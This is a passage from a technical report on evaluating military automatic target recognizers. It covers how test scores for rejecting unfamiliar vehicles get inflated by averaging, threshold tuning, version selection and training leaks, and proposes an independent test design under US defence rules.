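Averages in spoof tests can hide a weak point that an attacker could exploit. Since 2011, LivDet has also tested complete scanners, with people presenting spoofs to them. In 2015, one scanner missed 6.29% of all spoofs but 28% of those made from play-doh. If an attacker used only play-doh, the scanner would catch 72% of the spoofs instead of the 93.7% in the test, so the test score would be inflated by about 22 points. The best scanner in 2017 missed 1.62% of all spoofs and 10% of the play-doh ones. These rates were measured, unlike those for the ten decoy designs above, and an attacker would not need much skill to find the weak material.

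The international standard for this kind of testing, ISO/IEC 30107-3, has a rule against such averages. According to *5.1 ISO/IEC 30107 Series*, an online guide, testers must report the share of missed attacks separately for each type of attack. In the guide's example, a system stops every printed photograph but misses half the replays on a screen, so testers must report both 0% and 50%.

If recognizer testers followed the same rule, the user could calculate the rejection rate for any expected mix of the tested vehicles and see the worst one.

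iTeh's catalogue entry for the standard *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) describes the diversity of attack types as a statistical problem and says the standard recommends repeated rounds of testing to find the artefacts that work best. For vehicles, a tester could similarly try ten arrangements of nets and panels, keep the two that the recognizer rejects least often, and vary those further. This imitates an opponent with good access to the recognizer, so the result is closer to a worst case than to an average.

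The tester should take fresh images of the design that came out lowest and use them to measure the rate it reports. A design can come out lowest partly by luck, in which case the images used to select it will make it look more dangerous than it is.

### The missing military measurement

None of the military studies described so far measures score inflation for a recognizer in service. An army that has compared its test scores with results from the field would have good reason to keep the comparison secret.

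Comparing a recognizer's test score with its performance in the field would also be hard to do well. It would require the test results, images of the unfamiliar vehicles the recognizer later encountered, and the true identity of each one. Identities are easiest to establish for vehicles that somebody examined closely, for example after an attack. If the recognizer rejects a truck as unknown and the truck drives away, nobody may ever learn what it was. The cases with known identities would then include too many vehicles that the recognizer misnamed and too few that it correctly rejected, which would make the inflation look larger than it is.

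An army could avoid that bias by collecting images independently of the recognizer's decisions. It could keep a copy of each version of the recognizer, with its original threshold, and run it on every new vehicle type that its intelligence staff identify, whether or not the recognizer in the field has encountered that type. To estimate the inflation directly, the army would subtract the rejection rate on these later types, weighted by how many of each the opponent fields, from the rate at release. After a year it might have identified only five new types, so the estimate would be very rough. Keeping the same copies for several years would add more types and show how quickly each version gets worse.

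## Keeping the test unknowns independent of the developer

A rejection rate can also be too high because the developer has already used the test unknowns in some way. A developer who never trained on the borrowed launcher may still have used its images to set a threshold, or chosen a detector because it rejected the launcher more often than another did. The developer may also have started from a network that somebody else trained on photographs of the launcher. In any of these cases, rejecting the launcher is weak evidence that the recognizer would reject a vehicle the developer has never come across.

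### Thresholds set on the test images

The threshold is probably the most common way that information about the test unknowns leaks to the developer. The quickest way to find a good threshold is to look at the scores of the test images. Lee and Kim did this openly in a demonstration with the ten MSTAR classes. They trained a network on five classes and tested it on 3,502 images of all ten. They then set the threshold at the class probability that best separated known from unknown targets in those same images. Flynn and colleagues also chose their threshold from the test curve. A user who has to set the threshold beforehand will rarely do as well.

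Lee and Kim argue that a threshold tuned on a few test unknowns becomes less accurate as new kinds of unknown turn up. Their demonstration supports the slightly different point that results can get much worse even when the best threshold hardly changes. When they swapped the known and unknown halves, the old threshold was still close to the best one, but the scores of the two groups overlapped much more.

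Sonar researchers have similar trouble. DRDC Atlantic (2013), a Canadian defence laboratory, got good results on a large and difficult set of sonar images, but only with carefully chosen thresholds. In its later analysis, the laboratory emphasized how hard it is to choose good thresholds in advance.

A developer can avoid the leak by setting the threshold on library images alone, for example at the point where the recognizer wrongly rejects 5% of library images kept out of training.

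### The best of twenty versions

Choosing between recognizers by their scores on the test unknowns leaks information about those unknowns, even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions, each of which would reject 75% of the unknown vehicles it met in use. On the few vehicles in the test, their measured rates scatter around 75% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the scatter is normal and independent, the highest of the 20 measured rates is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the average, at about 90%. With five versions, it would be about 84%.

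The developer reports the 90% honestly, but the winning version will reject 75% of new vehicles, like all the others. Selection inflates the best score less when versions share most of their design, because they also share errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the best would score about 86%. An opponent can also benefit from selection by building only the decoy that recognizers reject least often.

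The remedy is to choose a version of the recognizer using one set of unknown vehicles and measure its performance on a different set. New images of the same vehicles aren't enough, because most of the luck in the chosen version's score may come from which vehicles the tester had.

### Training on relatives of the test unknowns

Outlier exposure gives the developer another way to use the test unknowns, because it trains the recognizer on images of objects outside the library. Let *p*ₖ(*x*) be the probability that the network gives to class *k* for an image *x*, and let *y* be the correct class of a library image. With *K* library classes, the usual loss, which training tries to make small, is

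loss = average over library images of [−log *p*ᵧ(*x*)] + *w* · average over outliers of [−(1/*K*) · Σₖ log *p*ₖ(*x*)]

The first part rewards naming library vehicles correctly and confidently. The second rewards spreading probability evenly across the classes for an outlier, and is smallest when every class gets 1/*K*. The weight *w* sets how much the second part counts.

Suppose the library has ten classes, and the network assigns an outlier a probability of 0.9 of being a T-72 and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. Using natural logarithms, this image contributes 4.06 to the second average. It would contribute 2.30 if the network gave each class a probability of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the network away from the confident answer.

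Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, tested how widely the lesson applies. They used collections of aircraft, car, butterfly and bird photographs, each with 90 to 200 known classes and 12 to 55 withheld ones. They removed anything related to the test unknowns from the training outliers, and measured how many unknowns each method rejected when it wrongly rejected 5% of known images.

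Most methods rejected more than about 80% of very different unknowns, such as butterflies shown to a bird classifier. When the unknowns were classes withheld from the same collection, every method rejected fewer than 30% of them in three of the four collections. Outlier exposure helped with the very different unknowns, but it did not reliably beat a plain classifier on the similar ones.

If outlier exposure makes a recognizer much better at rejecting an unfamiliar tank, the tester should first check whether the outliers included closely related vehicles. Zhang and colleagues criticize an earlier study for using a large labelled photograph collection as training outliers and then testing on birds and dogs that overlapped with it. They say this overlap arguably made detection trivial.

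A military overlap could be harder to notice. A developer might train on the SA-8's reload vehicle as an outlier, and a tester might then use the SA-8 launcher as an unknown. The two sets would share no images or class names, but the vehicles are built on similar chassis. Training on the reload vehicle is fine, and may help a great deal if an opponent fields SA-8s, but the launcher then can't represent an unfamiliar vehicle in the test.

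Zhang and colleagues propose a way to cover similar unknowns without collecting any. They blend a library image with an outlier and train the network to be less confident the more outlier the blend contains. If the library image makes up a share *m* of the blend, the network should give that image's class a probability of *m* + (1 − *m*)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. With ten classes, a blend that is 70% T-72 should be given a 73% probability of being a T-72. On all four collections, the method detected both similar and very different unknowns at least about as well as its competitors, and often better.

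### Networks that have already seen the vehicle

Many developers start from a network that another organization trained on a huge collection of web images. Such a collection very likely includes tanks as common as the T-62. A developer who then withholds the T-62 withholds it only from the last stage of training, and the network may already have features that distinguish a T-62 from a T-72.

Those features might make the T-62 easier to reject, or they might make it harder if the network has learned to group all tanks together. Either way, the recognizer would not treat the T-62 as it would a launcher that first appears next year. The leak should matter most for recognizers that use ordinary cameras, since a photograph of a tank looks little like its radar image. Inkawhich avoided it in his radar work by pretraining on a collection that contained no MSTAR vehicles.

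Testers can look for the leak if they know when the pretraining images were collected. They could compare the rejection rate on vehicles that people have photographed for decades with the rate on vehicles that first appeared after the images were collected. A large gap would suggest a leak, though it may also arise because newer vehicles look less like those in the library.

### Tuning a detector without unknowns

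Developers often tune on unknowns because they need data to choose their detectors' settings. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when developers have no unknowns to tune on. The team, from the defence company RTX and Yale University, used everyday photographs, not military images.

They compared three substitutes for real unknowns. One is random noise. Another is a library image with a small change computed to confuse the classifier. The third, their own method, uses withheld training classes:

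1. Leave out some of the training classes at random and train a copy of the network on the rest.
2. Look for detector settings that separate the left-out classes from the others.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and keep the settings with the best average AUROC.
4. Use those settings on the original network, which has trained on every class.

One of their detectors, KNN, measures the distance from an image's features to its *K*-th nearest neighbour among the training images. Its only setting is *K*, which they varied from 1 to 500. These are its AUROCs with a standard network trained on 1,000 classes of photographs:

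| Test unknowns | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered images | Tuned on withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (similar to known classes) | 0.550 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| NINCO | 0.652 | 0.797 | 0.799 |
| iNaturalist | 0.638 | 0.864 | 0.860 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.775 | 0.870 | 0.869 |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.969 |

With one network and one value of *K*, tuned on withheld classes, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 depending on which unknowns were in the test. On iNaturalist, tuning on altered images instead of noise raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.86.

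A tester with only the Textures images would have missed almost all of this. AUROC on those images was above 0.95 with any of the three, so the poorly tuned detector would have passed.

Tuning doesn't always have this effect. With a smaller network on the same 1,000 classes, KNN scored 0.62 or 0.63 on iNaturalist with each of the three substitutes. On a set of ten classes, the substitutes gave nearly identical results on every kind of unknown.

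Tuning can help or hurt a detector more when the detector has more settings. PLF, which has seven, did best when tuned on withheld classes in 10 of 12 comparisons on the two small-image collections. When the known images came from 100 classes and the unknowns were handwritten digits, its AUROC was 0.52 after tuning on noise and 0.79 after tuning on withheld classes. Mondal and colleagues write that their method was best for PLF on all five kinds of unknown with the standard 1,000-class network, but their results show it was best on only three.

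They also compared their method of withholding classes with tuning on real unknowns supplied by a benchmark. For PLF on the 1,000 classes, withheld classes gave a slightly higher AUROC on similar unknowns (0.781 against 0.768) and a lower one on very different unknowns (0.919 against 0.953). However, the supplied tuning images came from OpenImage-O, which also provides one of the three test sets of very different unknowns. This leak may favour the supplied images.

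Military developers could easily use this procedure. For the ten-class set, Mondal and colleagues left out between one and five classes, with ten random draws for each number, so they trained 50 copies of a small network. A ten-vehicle library would need about as many. The developer could then tune the detector without any outside vehicles, which would leave every vehicle the tester can borrow available for the test.

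### What a sequestered set hides

The standard protection against leaks is a sequestered test set. An independent tester keeps the images, and the developer hands over the finished recognizer for the tester to run on them. Because the images never leave the tester's building, the developer can't tune a threshold on them or sort them into groups by appearance, as a contest entrant can.

Some blind tests hide less from developers. Anyone who registers for the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Target Detection Blind Test* can download an image of a scene and the spectral signatures of the targets in it. In one of the two datasets, the organizers withhold only the targets' locations. That suits a search problem, but in a test of rejection, releasing the signatures would reveal the unknowns to the developer.

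The MSTAR programme devoted significant resources to independent evaluations from early on, and Ross and Mossing credit these evaluations with a more mature understanding of what independence requires. The US Department of Defense (DoD) later had test packages called problem sets, and *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* describes their parts. Developers received widely distributed portions for development and self-testing, while the government kept a sequestered portion to judge the state of the art and whether a recognizer was ready to leave the laboratory.

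MSTAR's public images, which date from September 1995 and November 1996, have lost their value as independent test unknowns. When the Air Force Research Laboratory built its AdaptSAPS exercises from them in 2003, Wise and colleagues described the data as "completely unsequestered". The list of confusers was public, and the package disclosed after each image whether it had contained a target.

AdaptSAPS provides that feedback deliberately, to test whether a recognizer can learn during use, but as a result a confuser is unfamiliar only the first few times it appears. The rules also relied on users' good faith, because the image files still contained details such as the site and time of collection. Wise and colleagues asked users not to exploit what they knew about the MSTAR flights.

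A test set can also become outdated while it stays secret. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, reports that a US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board panel urged the service to update its image databases as targets and sensors changed. Programmes did not always pay for this. One programme changed its sensor between development and production, and its recognizer then did worse with the signatures the programme had collected at great expense. Sequestered images from the old sensor would have been out of date too.

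Each use of the set gives something away as well, even if the developer learns only "pass" or "fail". After *k* such answers there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the developer can arrive at no more than 2ᵏ different recognizers. Suppose the tester drew *N* vehicle types at random from all those the recognizer will meet. Then, with 95% confidence, the average rejection rate in the test exceeds the true one by no more than

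√((*k* · ln 2 + ln 20) / (2*N*))

whatever the developer did with the earlier answers. With 30 vehicle types and no earlier tests, the limit is 22 percentage points. After 12 tests it is 43. These are worst cases, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the answers will gain far less. But a tester who returns actual scores, as the MAVIC-C organizers did for up to 12 submissions, gives away more than one who returns "pass" or "fail".

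### Secret images, familiar choices

Sequestering the test images does not make the choice of unknowns independent of the developer. If the tester borrows vehicles from the same test range as the developer, or picks confusers from the same list of Soviet equipment, the unknowns will be new images of vehicles the developer already knows.

This is likely because the field is small. Ed Zelnio of the Air Force Research Laboratory suggested AdaptSAPS in 2003, advised the 2005 panel, and wrote the 2025 study of confuser rejection with Flynn and Ebersole. Two more of the panel's government advisers came from his directorate, and the panel's chair worked for Raytheon. Even when acting in good faith, people who have worked on the same vehicles for two decades will tend to think of the same unknowns.

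The panel wanted an independent body to certify recognizers before the Air Force bought them, much as a central facility in New Mexico tests inertial navigation systems. Dougherty says developers are naturally too enthusiastic about their systems' performance and calls for objective, experienced experts to check their claims. A single centre would hold every candidate to the same criteria, but it would also choose all the test unknowns, so if its staff never thought of decoys, no recognizer would be tested on them.

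### Four kinds of outside chooser

A test can instead draw its unknowns from people whose habits and motives differ from the developer's. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which studied software that must cope with unexpected changes, had one set of teams invent the changes and another build the software. For vehicles, this would mean paying a second group of experts and then obtaining or building whatever they invent. The main objection is that the invented vehicles may not resemble anything an army would field. Developers may also learn the inventors' habits after a few rounds.

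Red teams try to make the recognizer fail. DARPA's SABER programme aims to create such a team for battlefield systems that use AI. Repeated trials are expensive because each new arrangement of nets or panels needs a vehicle, a crew and another sensor flight. The main objection to red teams is that they have access to the recognizer, which an opponent would rarely have. A test director can limit this access, for instance by telling the team which decoys the recognizer identified as targets but withholding their scores.

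Intelligence analysts can propose modifications that a particular army is likely to make. Proposing a modification is much less expensive than building it, though analysts' time is scarce. But analysts extrapolate from what they have already seen, and they may have briefed the developer too. It helps to ask two offices separately, because the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many modifications both missed. If one office lists 20 modifications, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, there are roughly 20 × 15 / 10, or 30, plausible modifications. Together the offices have named 25, so about five are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the lists are independent, so if the offices share assumptions, they will have missed more than this estimate.

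Vehicles that first appear after the recognizer is trained are the ones a developer is least likely to have used, even through pretraining. The main burden is the time it takes to collect and identify them, and the main objection is that the results arrive after the army has decided to buy.

Budgets limit how many of these choosers a programme can afford. DoD's budget document *Automatic Target Recognition* lists a cost of about $7.5 million in fiscal year 2001 for one department-wide programme on recognizers. That year's work included creating the first department-wide problem sets for radar recognizers.

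### What US rules require

The most relevant US rules are in DoD Manual 5000.101, on testing systems that use AI, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual divides the data into four sets (DoD, 2024). Developers use a training set to train the model and a validation set to tune it. They share a third set with the testers so that both can evaluate the model in the same way. The fourth, the independent test set, stays with the testers.

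The independent set must include out-of-distribution samples, the manual's term for examples unlike the training data. It must also represent operational conditions and should grow more comprehensive over time. The test strategy must describe how the testers will build and maintain the set.

The manual doesn't specify how to choose the unknowns or who should propose them. It says the independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three. If an instance is a single image, another picture of the same confuser taken a second later would satisfy this rule. A tester who wants unfamiliar vehicles has to add a rule excluding every vehicle type the developer has used.

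The manual also requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and its records, so testers can check whether a proposed unknown appears there before relying on it. DoD suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data, and separately how well they match the operational environment. Testing of survivability and lethality must include attempts to evade the AI, which is red-team work.

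Under the manual, the programme manager and the testers also jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data. The manager's programme depends on the test result, so the agent's independence is worth checking.

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, more broadly requires testing to show that such weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on testing autonomous systems, lists the directive among the department's policies. The requirement gives testers a strong argument for including decoys and altered vehicles, but it doesn't provide a procedure for choosing the unknowns. The directive may not cover a recognizer that only helps an analyst sort images, while the manual covers systems that use AI more generally.

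### A test for a ten-vehicle recognizer

Suppose a developer has finished a recognizer with ten vehicles in its library. The developer freezes the software and its threshold, then gives the test agency a list of every vehicle used in training, tuning and outlier exposure, plus those used in pretraining, as far as anyone can tell. The agency removes anything on that list from the groups of unfamiliar vehicles. Each chooser sends proposals to the agency without seeing the other choosers' proposals.

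The numbers here are a suggestion, with about 30 images of each item:

| Group | Items | Who picks them | What the tester reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library vehicles, as a control | 20 (two of each type, none used in training) | Test agency | False rejections and wrong names, by vehicle and viewing angle |
| Developer's own confusers, in fresh images | 3 | Developer | Rejection rate for each, kept apart from the other groups |
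| Military vehicles outside the library | 12 | Test agency, with a novelty team | Rejection rate for each type, and the average with a range |
| Civilian vehicles | 10 | Drawn from a road count | Rejection rate for each, and wrong names per 1,000 vehicles passing |
| Modified library vehicles | 12 | Intelligence analysts, with expected answers from the user | The answers given for each modification |
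| Decoys | 5 | Red team | Share given a target's name, with fresh images of the worst |
| Vehicles first seen after training | About 5 in the first year | Everything that intelligence staff identify | Number rejected, by date |

That comes to 67 items and about 2,000 images, not counting those the red team uses in its search. Most of the effort goes into obtaining different vehicles. The tester reports results for every group at the same threshold and gives no overall rejection rate, so users can weight the groups themselves.

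Even twelve military vehicles support only a modest claim. If the recognizer rejects at least half the images of each of the twelve, the 95% upper limit on the share of such vehicle types that would fail this standard is 22%. That limit holds only if the twelve were drawn at random. The agency can come closer to a random draw by listing every vehicle it could borrow and choosing from the list by lot.

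The test includes the developer's own confusers to show how much tuning has helped. Suppose the developer reported a 90% rejection rate on its own images of its three confusers, the agency gets 84% on new images of them, and the twelve outside vehicles average 70%. The 6-point drop between the two sets of images of the same vehicles may be due to tuning on particular pictures or to the new site, and results for the library vehicles photographed at that site will help to show which.

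The further 14 points could mean that the developer tuned the recognizer to its three confusers or that the twelve vehicles are harder. The agency can test this with a recognizer from another developer who never had the three confusers. If that recognizer also does about 14 points worse on the twelve, they are probably harder. If it does equally well on both groups, tuning is the more likely cause.

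The agency should tell the developer which vehicles fooled the recognizer, since fixing those mistakes is one benefit of testing. Any vehicle it names then moves into the developer's group for the next round, and one of the outside choosers has to find a replacement.
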